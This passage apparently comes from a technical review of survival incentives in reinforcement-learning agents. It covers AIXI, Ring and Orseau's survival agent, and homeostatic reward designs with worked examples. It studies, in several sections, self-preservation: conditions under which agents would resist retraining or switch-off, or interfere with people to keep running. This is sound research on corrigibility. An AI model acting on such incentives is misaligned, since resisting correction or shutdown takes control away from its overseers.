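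This confidence does not extend to actions that AIXI has never tried. If it always stays away from a cliff, it gathers no evidence about whether jumping is fatal and may go on believing that it is. So AIXI with positive rewards still avoids whatever it expects to kill it, but it becomes less careful about risks it has already survived.

### An agent that only keeps its code intact

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, defines a survival agent whose only aim is to survive. The agent resembles AIXI, but its code is part of the environment, where other things can read and change it. Its utility is 1 on each step where its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. It tries to maximise the total over a fixed number of steps ahead.

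A companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), introduced the Simpleton Gambit, in which an agent can obtain an extremely high reward by changing itself so that it can only ever take a default action. According to LessWrong's reference entry *Simpleton Gambit*, a utility-maximising agent accepts because no other action brings as much utility. The survival agent's definition implies that it would refuse, because its utility depends on keeping its original code, not on reward. It would also refuse most upgrades, including ones that made it better at avoiding danger, because they would replace that code. It could gain from a change only if the new code later restored the original, and the agent then kept its original code for more time steps in total than it would have without the change.

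This aim makes the agent controllable by its environment. Ring and Orseau describe a world in which one of two actions deletes the agent's code for a single step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this world likely enough, it never tries that action again. If the action later becomes harmless, or even useful for survival, the agent will not find out. Exploring helps the survival agent foresee threats, but the agent stops exploring wherever doing so might alter its code.

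Ring and Orseau also found a case where an ordinary reward-seeking agent acts the same way. They gave it a "delusion box", which lets it rewrite its own inputs, including its reward. The agent sets its reward permanently to the maximum, and from then on it can lose reward only if something changes its code. They argue that the best reward-seeking agent and the best survival agent behave identically in a simplified world where an agent's code can change only into a program that repeats one action forever. The argument applies to agents that already know their environment, but Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to become similar over time.

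Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) later concluded in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of its changes and judges them by its current utility function. The survival agent does both, and its aim is stable. But this stability does not help a designer who needs to correct the agent, because every correction changes its code.

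### Survival as a goal, by design or by accident

A Hopper that could not move forward would still collect its healthy reward for staying upright, so survival has terminal value for it. Its designers added the reward deliberately, but they wanted a body that walks. Rewarding survival for its own sake makes a means into an end, which Sutton and Barto warn against, but it does little harm here because a body that has fallen over cannot walk.

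The looping imitator also gains from continuing, but its designers only wanted a copy of the expert, and the alive bonus was an unintended result of the logarithm they chose. The muscle-driven walker is an intermediate case. Its designers proved that the 1 in the reward was a survival incentive and relied on it in training, but it rewards the walker for staying within the limits of a normal gait.

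When rewards lie between 0 and 1, survival has only instrumental value for AIXI. If all its future rewards would be zero, AIXI loses nothing by dying. Adding 1 to every reward would change that, because even the worst possible step would then be better than death.

Survival is the entire purpose only for the survival agent, which Ring and Orseau designed as a standard of comparison, not as a machine to build. The agent values keeping its code unchanged, which is a narrower aim than staying in operation. In their model, an outside device always runs whatever code is present, so the model has no way to represent switching the agent off while leaving its code untouched. An agent with this aim has a clear reason to resist retraining, which rewrites its code. Whether it would resist being switched off depends on whether its designer counts time steps when the code is stored but not running as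 survival.

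## Rewards for reducing internal needs

A homeostatic agent's reward depends on its condition. Food gives it reward when it is hungry and may reduce its reward when it is full. How much it gains by continuing to run therefore depends on its current needs and how well it can meet them later, whereas an agent with an alive bonus gains from every further step, whatever its condition.

### From Hull's drives to a formula

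The American psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that deprivation puts an animal in an unpleasant state, which he called a drive. *A Bio-inspired Motivational Decision Making System for Social Robots* explains that, in Hull's theory, behaviour that reduces the drive becomes more likely when the same need returns. The theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but it did not easily explain several facts. Animals eat, drink and shiver before a deficit arises. People work for money, which relieves no bodily need. Animals also fail to learn to work for food delivered straight into a vein, though it corrects the deficit as well as a meal does.

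David McFarland, who later studied the work cycle of self-charging robots, found something similar with water in 1969. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for a drink. He then stopped the green key from giving water and added a yellow one. Animals that got water by mouth from the yellow key soon switched to it, and stopped pecking once they had drunk enough. Animals that got the same amount through a tube into the stomach never switched to the yellow key.

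In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), Keramati and Gutkin turned Hull's theory into a reward function. Reinforcement learning solves the first two problems because it gives value to anything that leads to relief later, including money and early shivering. To solve the third, they assume that an animal estimates its reward from the taste and smell of food, which predict the food's effect on the body. Food that the animal cannot taste therefore gives no reward.

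The theory represents the agent's internal state as a point H, with one coordinate for each regulated variable, such as glucose or temperature. The set point H* is another point in the same space. The drive measures how far apart they are:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

The drive, D, is calculated by raising each variable's deviation from its target to the power n, adding the results, and taking the m-th root. The reward for a step is the fall in drive, D(before) − D(after), so it is negative when the drive rises.

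The published versions differ in small ways that can confuse a reader. The drive is Euclidean distance when m = n = 2. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) gives m = n = 1 as the Euclidean case, but those values make the drive the sum of the deviations. It correctly states the condition for realistic behaviour as n > m > 1, while the 2011 paper swaps the two letters. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) uses m instead of n for the power, so its condition of m > n > 1 means the same thing.

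Take n = 4 and m = 2, and suppose an agent is 3 units short of food and has no other need. Its drive is √(3⁴) = 9. One unit of food lowers the drive to 4 and earns a reward of 5. Two units earn 8, so a bigger meal earns more, but not in proportion to its size. If the agent is only 1 unit short, one unit earns just 1, so the same food earns less when the agent is less hungry.

Other needs reduce the reward too. If the agent is also 3 units short of water, its drive is √(81 + 81), or about 12.7, and a unit of food lowers it to about 9.8. The food now earns 2.9 instead of 5. The 2011 paper and the review correctly give this effect as negative. The 2014 paper describes it correctly in words but prints the formula with the wrong sign. Finally, the agent avoids risk. If its only deficit is 3 units of food, a certain unit earns 5, but an even chance of two units or none earns 4 on average.

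Overshooting the set point is as bad as falling short of it by the same amount. If the agent has a deficit of 3, eating six units of food takes it 3 units past the set point and earns a reward of 0, and eating seven units earns −7. In some earlier models, the reward was the size of the meal multiplied by the animal's hunger, so it grew without limit as the meal got larger.

### Why seeking relief keeps an agent near its set point

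Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted deviation from the set point. Write D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive at successive steps. The return is then

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each drive after the first appears twice. The agent loses D₁ on reaching that state and gets it back on leaving, one step later and so multiplied by γ. The difference is (1 − γ)D₁. Doing the same for every drive gives

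D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, its starting drive, so when γ is below 1 it can raise the return only by lowering the sum in the second bracket, a total of its future drives in which later ones count for less.

When γ is 1, the second term disappears, and the total reward depends only on the first and last drives. Suppose an agent starts at drive 4. It can go straight to 0, or go up to 10 and then down to 0. Without discounting, it earns 4 on either route, because it gets back everything it lost on the way up. With γ at 0.9, it still earns 4 on the direct route, but the detour gives it −6 + 0.9 × 10 = 3.

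However, an agent that looks far enough ahead will accept a rise in drive if the later fall makes up for it. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a fever, which moves body temperature away from its set point but helps to end an infection.

The proof assumes only that the drive assigns a number to each internal state, so it would work equally well if the "set point" were a state that killed the agent. The reward is therefore useful for survival only because of the set point the designer chooses. A referee raised a related objection in a report that *eLife* published alongside Keramati and Gutkin's *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. The referee wrote that by defining drive as distance from the set point, Keramati and Gutkin had assumed much of what they said they had proved.

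A referee also objected to Keramati and Gutkin's argument that animals need to discount future rewards because they would otherwise see no harm in overheating to 45°C and cooling down again. The referee called this "bizarre", since an animal that reaches 45°C dies, and thought it more plausible that animals discount the future because it is hard to predict. Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation and added a simulation of agents that avoid dangerous states.

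### Simulated animals

That simulation has a single internal variable with a set point of 0. The agent starts at 30 with nothing learned, and on each trial it moves its internal state up or down by one unit. It chooses at random at first, so a long run in one direction is unlikely, and the chance of ten increases in a row is about one in a thousand. When it turns back, it has already learned that the last step outward reduced its reward, and it becomes less likely to take that step again. One agent never went beyond 40 in a million trials. Among 100,000 agents over 1,500 trials each, the average state settled at the set point, and the largest deviation was 61.

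This answers the referee less well than it seems to, because no deviation is fatal in the simulation. At least one agent more than doubled its starting deviation, and it would have died if the viability boundary had been at 50. The method also depends on small steps, since an agent that could jump 50 units in one action would have no chance to learn from the first few units. Keramati and Gutkin report that a limit appeared even with γ at 1, so discounting does not explain why these agents stayed safe.

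Their simulation of anticipation is based on an experiment with rats. Ethanol lowers a rat's temperature, but when a distinctive cue came before each daily injection, the drop shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. In the simulation, an agent that perceives the cue can start a warming response or do nothing, and ethanol follows an hour later either way. The value of each choice is the discounted fall in drive over the next 24 hours. On average across 500 agents, the warming response became more common with training and the temperature drop became smaller.

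The 2011 paper calculates that, if γ is close to 1, an agent should warm itself in advance by half the expected drop in temperature. Suppose a cue warns of a 2-degree drop that lasts one step, and the drive is the square of the deviation. An agent that does nothing will be 2 degrees too cold. One that first shivers enough to gain a degree will be 1 degree too warm and then 1 degree too cold, which is better because squaring makes one deviation worse than two half as large. With γ at 0.99, the returns are about −0.04 for doing nothing and −0.02 for shivering first. If the drive were the deviation itself, the agent would do slightly better not to shiver.

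To test risk aversion, Keramati and Gutkin put an agent in a box with two compartments. Both provided the same amount of energy on average, enough to replace what the agent used, but the amount varied more in one. The agent started at its set point and could stay or move on each trial. It learned to prefer the steadier compartment, where it was less likely to drift far from the set point.

They also describe an experiment that could distinguish their theory from thermostat-like models. A lever delivers 1 gram of food per press for an hour and then only 0.125 grams. In a thermostat-like model, the agent presses whenever it falls below its set point, so it goes directly from a slow, steady rate to a fast one. In their theory, the agent has learned to reduce its drive, so it waits the usual time, gets an eighth of the food it expected, and presses in a quick burst to make up the difference before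 settling down.

### What switch-off costs the agent

In Keramati and Gutkin's proof, every path ends at the set point, where the last drive is zero. Someone can switch an agent off in any state, so the last drive has to stay in the formula. If the agent's operation ends at step T, its return is

G = D(0) − (1 − γ)[D(1) + γD(2) + … + γᵀ⁻²D(T − 1)] − γᵀ⁻¹D(T)

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) proves an identity of this form and points out that no policy can earn more reward than the starting drive, D(0).

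Switching off at step T is worth the same to the agent as staying on with its drive fixed at D(T) forever, because the agent earns reward only when its drive changes, and in neither case does it change again. If the agent stays on, the remaining terms of its series add up to (1 − γ)(γᵀ⁻¹ + γᵀ + …)D(T), which equals γᵀ⁻¹D(T), the last term in the formula.

The weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the sum they form is a weighted average of the agent's future drives. An optimal agent has a reason to resist shutdown if that average would be lower than its present drive, because it gains by staying on, and it loses by staying on if the average would be higher.

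An agent with a drive of 4 that can reach 0 in one step and stay there loses a reward of 4 if someone switches it off first. The loss is smaller if the drive would have fallen later, because later rewards are discounted. If the same reduction comes on the tenth step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the agent loses about 1.5. An agent already at its set point has nothing to gain by continuing, because its drive cannot fall below zero.

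In the original theory, the internal state changes only when the agent acts or something disturbs it. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, identified this as a limitation, since an agent could reach its set point once and never need to act again. Such an agent would be indifferent to being switched off. They gave their agent a body whose internal state keeps drifting, so it has to keep eating and resting, as an animal does.

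With drift, the agent's preference about being switched off changes over the course of a day. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent's drive rises from 0 to 1 between meals and falls back to 0 when it eats, with each change taking one step. Just before a meal, continuing is worth about 0.53, so the agent would resist switch-off. Just after the meal, continuing is worth about −0.53, because the agent will get hungry next. If it controls its own switch, its best plan is to eat and then turn itself off, which earns 1.

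The same agent could prefer being switched off to running without food. If its drive will rise by 1 on each of the next five steps and then stay at 5, continuing is worth about −4.1. It would therefore have a reason to stop someone from locking the food cupboard and, if it failed, to switch itself off.

This agent loses reward when it starves because its drive rises, not because it dies. If it died suddenly at the set point, it would lose none. The risk of starving can still make it very careful, especially if its body is what *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) calls "vulnerable", meaning that a worse internal state makes recovery harder. Such an agent should look for food early, while it can still reach it.

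Survival has only instrumental value for an agent rewarded for reducing its internal needs, because the agent must keep running to receive those rewards. If all other rewards are held equal, survival adds no reward of its own.

### Rewarding the level of the drive

A designer could skip the subtraction and set the reward at each step to −D, where D is the drive after the step. The equivalence proof shows that this level reward leads to the same best policy as drive reduction for agents that never stop. The two rewards create different incentives when an agent can be switched off.

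The table shows how much an agent gains by staying on rather than being switched off, when γ is 0.9. If the number is positive, an optimal agent would resist being switched off, and if it is negative, the agent would prefer to stop. In the last column, a constant of 2 is added to the level reward.

| If the agent stays on | Fall in drive | −D | 2 − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive goes from 4 to 0 and stays there | 4 | 0 | 20 |
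| Drive stays at 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Drive stays at 1 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Drive stays at 3 | 0 | −30 | −10 |

If the reward is −D, where D is the agent's drive, being switched off earns zero from then on, the same as staying at the set point forever. Zero is the most the agent can earn, so it never has a reason to resist switch-off. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant drive of 1 has a value of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, so the agent prefers to be switched off. Adding 2 to each step's reward changes that value to +10, and the agent now resists at the same drive. The added constant acts as an alive bonus, and the agent resists switch-off unless its drive is likely to average more than 2.

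Keramati and Gutkin mention an older design by Hugues Bersini (1994), who punished an agent only when its internal state left the viability zone. Inside the zone, that agent earns zero whether it is on or off, so it has no incentive to resist being switched off. If it expects to leave the zone, it has an incentive to be switched off first.

A designer may choose one of these rewards for reasons unrelated to switch-off. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, 2021) compared several homeostatic rewards from earlier studies in agents that learned to control their own movements, and the rewards based on a difference in drive performed best. A designer who follows this result gets an agent that resists switch-off when it is in need, even if the designer never considered switch-off.

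### The link to reward shaping

The two rewards are related through reward shaping, a standard way to speed up learning by adding hints to the reward. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward at each step. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) restates the classic guarantee that these hints don't change the best policy as long as the potentials stay fixed.

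Yoshida and colleagues note that homeostatic reward can be understood in these terms. If the potential is minus the drive, the hint for a step from drive D to drive D′ is D − γD′. The fall in drive is then

D − D′ = (D − γD′) − (1 − γ)D′

The reward for reducing drive combines a shaping hint with a small penalty proportional to the drive that remains. With γ at 0.9, a step from drive 4 to drive 3 gives a reward of 1, which is a hint of 1.3 minus a penalty of 0.3. In a task that never ends, the hint speeds up learning without changing the agent's aim, which is set by the penalty. At γ = 1 the penalty vanishes and only the hint remains, so the equivalence proof fails.

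Potential-based shaping can change which behavior is optimal in a task that ends. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that, over T steps, shaping adds γᵀ times the final potential to the return and subtracts the starting potential. The agent cannot change the starting potential, but it may be able to influence the final one by choosing where it ends up. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step normally subtracts the potential added on the step before, but no step follows the last one, so the final potential is never subtracted. The usual remedy is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero, which *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits to Grześ (2017).

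This remedy makes switch-off attractive to a homeostatic agent. Suppose the agent is switched off at drive 4. Under plain drive reduction it gets nothing, because its drive has not changed. If the designer sets the final potential to zero, the hint for the last step is 4, and after the penalty of 0.4 the agent earns 3.6, almost as much as it would get from satisfying every need. The remedy still works as intended, since it restores the aim of the level reward, and under that aim the agent does better when its penalties stop.

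A programming error could have the same effect. Simulations often reset an agent's internal variables when an episode ends. If the software resets them to their set points before it calculates the last reward, the agent's needs seem to vanish, and an agent with a drive of 4 would receive a reward of 4 for stopping. Metoyer's software avoids this by calculating the reward before it resets the needs.

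### Optimal agents and trained ones

All these results describe optimal policies. No published experiment appears to have trained a homeostatic agent and then given it a way to prevent or allow its own shutdown. A trained agent may behave quite differently from an optimal one, because it learns only from situations it has met and may learn badly even from those.

Some of Metoyer's agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They got a reward for reaching the goal and a homeostatic reward based on three needs, which were to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew with time. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 0.75.

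When the needs grew fast, by 1/20 per step, most of the agents learned to pick up and drop the key repeatedly until the episode ended. This kept one need low while the other two rose to nearly their maximum. Nine of these agents averaged a discounted return of −0.936 when Metoyer tested them on 200 layouts. On every layout, they could have earned at least 0.966 by reaching the goal. In the episodes where they failed to reach it, their best return was −0.535.

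The agents would have earned a higher total reward in those failed episodes if someone had switched them off at the start, because they would have received zero. They could not learn this in training, where an episode ended only at the goal or at the time limit. The reward formula does not predict whether the trained agents would press an off switch if they were offered one.

### When the drive measures the chance of death

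Some researchers see homeostatic reward as a survival motive in its own right. Yoshida and colleagues write that Hulme, Morville and Gutkin argued in *Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control* (2019) that the properties of the drive fit the way an animal's chance of survival falls as its internal state gets worse. If so, an agent that reduces its drive also lowers its risk of death.

*On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) derives a reward from the aim of staying alive. An agent's chance of surviving many steps is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so the reward for each step can be the logarithm of the chance of surviving it. This reward is never positive, and it is zero only when survival is certain.

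In Yoshida's test, an agent moves around a grid of nine squares. Its battery holds 100 units and loses 1 per step. Eating one kind of object adds 5 units, and eating another halves the agent's chance of survival. The agent does not know at first which is which. Its chance of surviving a step is also proportional to exp(−(E − 60)²/1000), where E is the battery level, a bell-shaped curve that peaks at 60. Taking the logarithm gives −(E − 60)²/1000, a level reward with a set point of 60 and a drive that grows with the square of the deviation. At a level of 50, the agent has about a 90% chance of surviving each step and gets a reward of −0.1. Over ten such steps the rewards add up to −1, which corresponds to a 37% chance of surviving all ten. Yoshida reports that the agent learned to survive with this reward.

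The agent maximises the average logarithm of its chance of survival, not the average chance, so its reward does not exactly match survival. Suppose it can choose a 50% chance of survival, or toss a coin between certain survival and a 10% chance. The coin gives it a 55% chance overall, but the average logarithm is −1.15 for the coin and −0.69 for the sure 50%, so it chooses the sure 50%. Yoshida proves that the agent's objective is a lower bound on the logarithm of the true chance of survival. Raising the objective therefore tends to keep the agent alive, but an agent that maximised the true chance would sometimes take more risks.

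The derivation also depends on a fixed number of steps that all count towards the total. If reward stops when the agent dies or someone switches it off, the log-survival reward has the same flaw as any other reward of −D. With γ at 0.9, an agent that expects to stay at a battery level of 50 for ever faces a return of −1 but can get zero by stopping, so the reward would favour switch-off even though Yoshida derived it from the aim of survival.

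The survival reading covers switch-off only if the designer keeps penalizing the agent after it is off and counts being off as a kind of death. If the designer gives the off state a survival chance of 0.001 per step, the agent receives a penalty of 6.9 for every remaining step, so it has a strong reason to keep anyone away from the switch. If the survival chance instead still depends only on the battery level, an agent with a battery at 60 would lose nothing by being switched off.

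The designer has the same choice with the reward that Keramati and Gutkin proposed. Even if the drive tracks the risk of death perfectly, an agent rewarded for a fall in drive gains only when its chance of survival improves, so an agent that is already safe has nothing to gain. The designer can change this by assigning a drive to the off state. If that drive is 10, an agent at its set point, where drive is 0, loses 10 when someone switches it off, and an agent stuck at drive 4 loses 6. Both would resist, and survival would have terminal value for them. If the drive for the off state is 2, the agent at its set point still resists, but the one stuck at 4 gains 2 from being switched off.

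Without such an addition, the survival reading holds only for dangers, such as hunger and cold, that first push an internal variable away from its set point. It does not cover an off switch, which usually leaves those variables unchanged until the agent shuts down. Hulme and colleagues suggest that adding survival constraints to homeostatic reinforcement learning could avoid some of its problems.

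## Simulated and physical bodies trained only on their internal state

With a homeostatic reward, a designer could in principle specify only a body's needs and let the agent discover walking, searching and eating for itself. Naoto Yoshida, a roboticist at Kyoto University, has tested this idea in a series of deep reinforcement learning experiments, in which a neural network learns to turn what the agent senses into actions.

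### From a survival probability to a walking body

Yoshida's early agents had rewards derived from their chance of surviving many steps, so food and poison affected reward only through their effect on survival. *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* reports that the agents learned to eat food, avoid poison and stabilise their essential variables, even when they had to learn from images.

In 2021 Yoshida moved on to agents that controlled their own movements, and rewarding a fall in drive worked best for them. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) reports that a simpler reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour. This is to be expected, because an agent rewarded for each piece of food has no reason to stop when it is full.

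In 2024 Yoshida and three co-authors published *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* in the journal *Neural Networks*. Standard simulated walkers are rewarded for moving forward, but the agents in this paper did not need that reward. Yoshida and colleagues explain in their 2025 review that a hungry body has to move to reach food, so it learns whole-body movement as a side effect of controlling its internal state. The agents learned to walk, navigate and forage this way.

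### A four-legged body with two nutrients

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) asked whether such agents also balance their diets as animals do. They put a simulated four-legged body with eight joints in a walled room with ten red and ten blue food balls. A neural network sets the torque on each joint every 0.05 seconds of simulated time. It receives the body's posture and joint movements, the distance to the nearest ball of each colour in 20 directions, and the levels of two nutrients, also called red and blue.

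Both nutrients have a set point of 0. In the basic version, each falls by 0.00015 per step, and eating a ball raises the nutrient of the same colour by 0.1. One ball therefore offsets 667 steps of decline, or about 33 seconds. The agent dies and the episode ends if either nutrient leaves the range from −1 to 1. Otherwise, the episode ends after 60,000 steps, or 50 minutes. An agent that started at the set point and never ate would die in under six minutes.

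The reward for each step is

R = 100(d − d′) − C, with d = red² + blue²

where d is the drive before the step and d′ the drive after it. C is a small cost, equal to 0.005 times the squared deviation from an upright posture plus 0.0005 times the squared torque. Strictly speaking, then, the agent does not learn from its nutrients alone, since the posture cost also nudges it towards standing properly. Training took 150 million steps, or about 87 days of simulated time.

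### What keeps the agent away from the boundary

This formula does not penalise death. When a nutrient level crosses the boundary, the agent receives the usual reward for its last change in drive and no further reward after that.

The agent stays away from the boundary because it loses reward on the way there. If it starts at the set point and keeps eating red balls, the first carries a penalty of 1, the second 3, the third 5, and so on up to 19 for the tenth, which brings it to the boundary with a total loss of 100. Running out of one nutrient also loses it 100, spread over thousands of steps, and an agent that eats nothing runs out of both at once and loses 200. As a nutrient runs low, the reward for eating a ball that supplies it grows from 1 at −0.1 to 17 at −0.9.

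An agent that dies also loses the reward it could have earned by recovering, as under any drive-reduction reward, but this loss has little influence on it until death is close. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice, a reward 667 steps away is weighted at about a thousandth of its value. Such an agent eats mainly because the next ball will soon earn it reward, and the prospect of starving in five minutes adds almost no incentive.

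Once the agent has a routine, it loses 1 unit of reward as a nutrient drifts from 0 to −0.1, regains it by eating, and is penalized for posture and effort throughout. Its average reward over this cycle is slightly below zero, so it would do better to stop if it could do so without penalty. It can't do this in the simulation, because it can die only after a large rise in drive, which reduces its reward. An off switch would avoid that penalty by stopping the agent without changing its nutrient levels.

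### Metabolism, motivation and diet

To compare the agents with animals, Yoshida and colleagues borrowed a test from nutritional biology. An animal that can choose freely between foods settles on a typical intake of each nutrient. If an experimenter then offers it only one unbalanced food, it must eat too much of one nutrient, go short of another, or compromise. In the agents' version, every ball now contained the same mixture, and the experimenters varied that mixture from 20% to 80% red between tests. The agents lived on each mixture for 8,000 steps without further learning.

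Yoshida and colleagues trained agents with three kinds of metabolism and the same reward. The study's numbers make it possible to calculate what an ideal agent would do on food that is 80% red, starting from the set point:

| Metabolism | Compromise | Balls eaten in 8,000 steps | How long the agent can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body uses up each nutrient separately | Get as close as possible to the usual intake of both | 18 | About 9,400 steps |
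| A surplus of one nutrient covers a shortage of the other | Exceed one target by as much as it misses the other | 24 | Indefinitely |
| Red stays constant whatever the agent eats | Meet the target for blue and ignore red | 60 | Indefinitely |

The trained agents largely reproduced these three compromises, all of which biologists had seen in locusts. The main exception was the agents that used up each nutrient separately, which had learned to look for blue balls when they were short of blue. In the test, they kept collecting blue balls out of habit, even though these contained the same mixture as red ones, and so took in far too much red.

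Yoshida and colleagues then kept the separate metabolism but changed the agent's motivation by weighting the blue nutrient 2, 4, 8 or 16 times as heavily as the red one in the drive. As the weight on blue increased, the agents let red stray further from its set point, and their diets became more like those of the agents whose red level never changed.

For these agents, however, too much red was still fatal. On food that is 80% red, an agent that minimized a drive weighted 16 to 1 would die of excess red after about 4,400 steps. With equal weights, it would starve of blue after about 9,400 steps, and no diet could keep it alive longer than about 11,100. So an agent can follow its homeostatic reward perfectly and still shorten its life if the weights don't match what its body can tolerate. Many of the actual agents died early. In some conditions, too few survived 8,000 steps to give a useful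 average, and Yoshida and colleagues left those conditions out. The averages they reported include only survivors, so the published diets look safer than they were.

### Shelters and real motors

In *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning*, an agent learned only from its internal state in Crafter, an open-ended survival game. It gathered food and water, an obvious result of a homeostatic reward. Less obviously, it also attacked enemies and built shelters. Enemies affect its reward only through the variables it regulates, so attacking them has instrumental value. This is the clearest case in Yoshida's experiments of an agent acting against a threat, and it depends on the threat affecting those variables.

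Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi applied the method to a real robot in a 2024 preprint, *Synthesising integrated robot behaviour through reinforcement learning for homeostasis*. The robot sensed its own internal state (interoception) through physical measurements inside the machine, as Yoshida (2024) reports in *Development of the adaptive agent for homeostasis and analysis of its cognitive development*. This is an advance on the simulated nutrients, whose effects the designer programs. A simulation can also reset a dead agent millions of times, whereas a burnt-out motor in a robot has to be replaced.

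Internal state can also act as a constraint while an agent learns another task. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave a walking robot's policy access to its motor temperatures and added rewards that discourage overheating, which can trigger the robot's overheat protection and cut a long job short. The robot therefore learns to avoid one kind of forced stop, but its designers wanted this so that it could keep walking.

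### One learner for each need

The four-legged agent adds up the changes in its two needs before learning from them. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues kept the needs separate in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023). An earlier paper from the same project, *Modularity Benefits Reinforcement Learning Agents With Competing Homeostatic Drives*, compares two designs. In one, a single network estimates the total return from each action. In the other, each internal variable has its own learner with its own reward, and a separate decision process combines the learners' outputs.

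Suppose the decision process adds the learners' scores. The food learner gives left a score of 5 and right a score of 1, while the water learner gives left 0 and right 3. Left totals 5 and right totals 4, so the agent goes left. After a meal, the food learner's scores drop towards zero because it has little to gain in either direction, so the agent goes right to drink. Each learner can compute its scores without information about the other's need.

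The agent with separate learners did better in complex environments, and Yoshida and colleagues describe the study as being of outstanding interest. The advantage need not come from different aims, because with a drive like red² + blue², the separate rewards add up to the reward a single learner would get. Splitting them changes how the agent learns but not what it is rewarded for. Death still carries no penalty of its own, although it ends every learner's rewards at once.

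### Avoiding death without a reward

In *Reward is not Necessary*, Ringstrom (2022) designed an agent that has needs but receives no reward for meeting them. If it fails to plan and carry out tasks such as finding food, it can get trapped in an absorbing internal state that represents death.

The agent chooses its goals by their effect on its empowerment, which measures how much control it has over what happens next. If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. An agent that can reach eight states has an empowerment of 3 bits. A plan that lets it reach sixteen scores +1, because its empowerment rises to 4 bits. A plan that kills it scores −3, because a dead agent has only one possible future and therefore an empowerment of 0. The agent looks for food because starving would reduce its empowerment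 to 0.

The paper's title somewhat overstates the difference from reinforcement learning, because the agent still scores its plans and picks the highest-scoring one. But the score comes from the agent's model of what it will be able to do. If that model includes the off state, Ringstrom's agent loses all its control when someone switches it off, however well fed it is, whereas the four-legged agent loses nothing if it is at its set point. Ringstrom's agent therefore has a reason to resist at any time, and most of all when it has many options.

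### Scarcity, conflict and disturbance

In *planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), agents minimise a combination of homeostatic error and movement effort, and they stock up when resources are sparse. Going past a set point before a long trip adds some error now but avoids a larger deficit later. Changing a set point can also make the agents switch abruptly between behaviours.

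Conflict between needs has had more attention. *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration* (2022) gave a simulated agent a need for water and a need for warmth, then gradually shrank the warm area and moved it away from the water. Over 50 runs, the agent consistently shifted its movements to follow the warmth. Its drives inhibited each other and the stronger one controlled steering, so the agent did not learn this behavior from reward.

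A homeostatic reward is not enough when the food supply changes and the agent has no memory. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025), agents chose at each step between resting and trying one of three places, only one of which had food. The right choice gave food 90% of the time, and the food moved about once every 100 steps. Energy fell by 0.05 per step and food added 0.12, so an agent at its set point would starve in 20 steps without food.

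An agent that sensed only its present energy did not survive for long unless the food stayed in one place, because it could not tell from a single reading whether its last choice had helped. Agents with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and a record of their last action did much better. They followed the food when it moved, and did better still if they could see their last four energy readings. All of these agents had the same homeostatic reward. In *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, Horibe and Yoshida (2024) proposed that memory would let an agent motivated only by homeostasis learn to explore, which this result supports. They also expected such agents to form an internal model of the world, but this experiment does not establish that.

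Laurencon and colleagues simulated a continuous-time agent that could not die. It starts with low levels of two resources and doesn't know where to find more. Early on, both levels fell below zero, which they call a "shock state". The agent then found the resources, and in the longer runs it kept both levels near their set points. In Yoshida's experiments, crossing a boundary would have ended the episode. Because Laurencon's agent could recover from negative resource levels, which are impossible in reality, the simulation shows that it can learn from a bad start but gives no evidence that it would avoid running out if doing so were fatal.

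This agent also had two kinds of fatigue that could stop it from moving. Neither was part of its drive, so rest was useful only because an exhausted agent could not fetch food.

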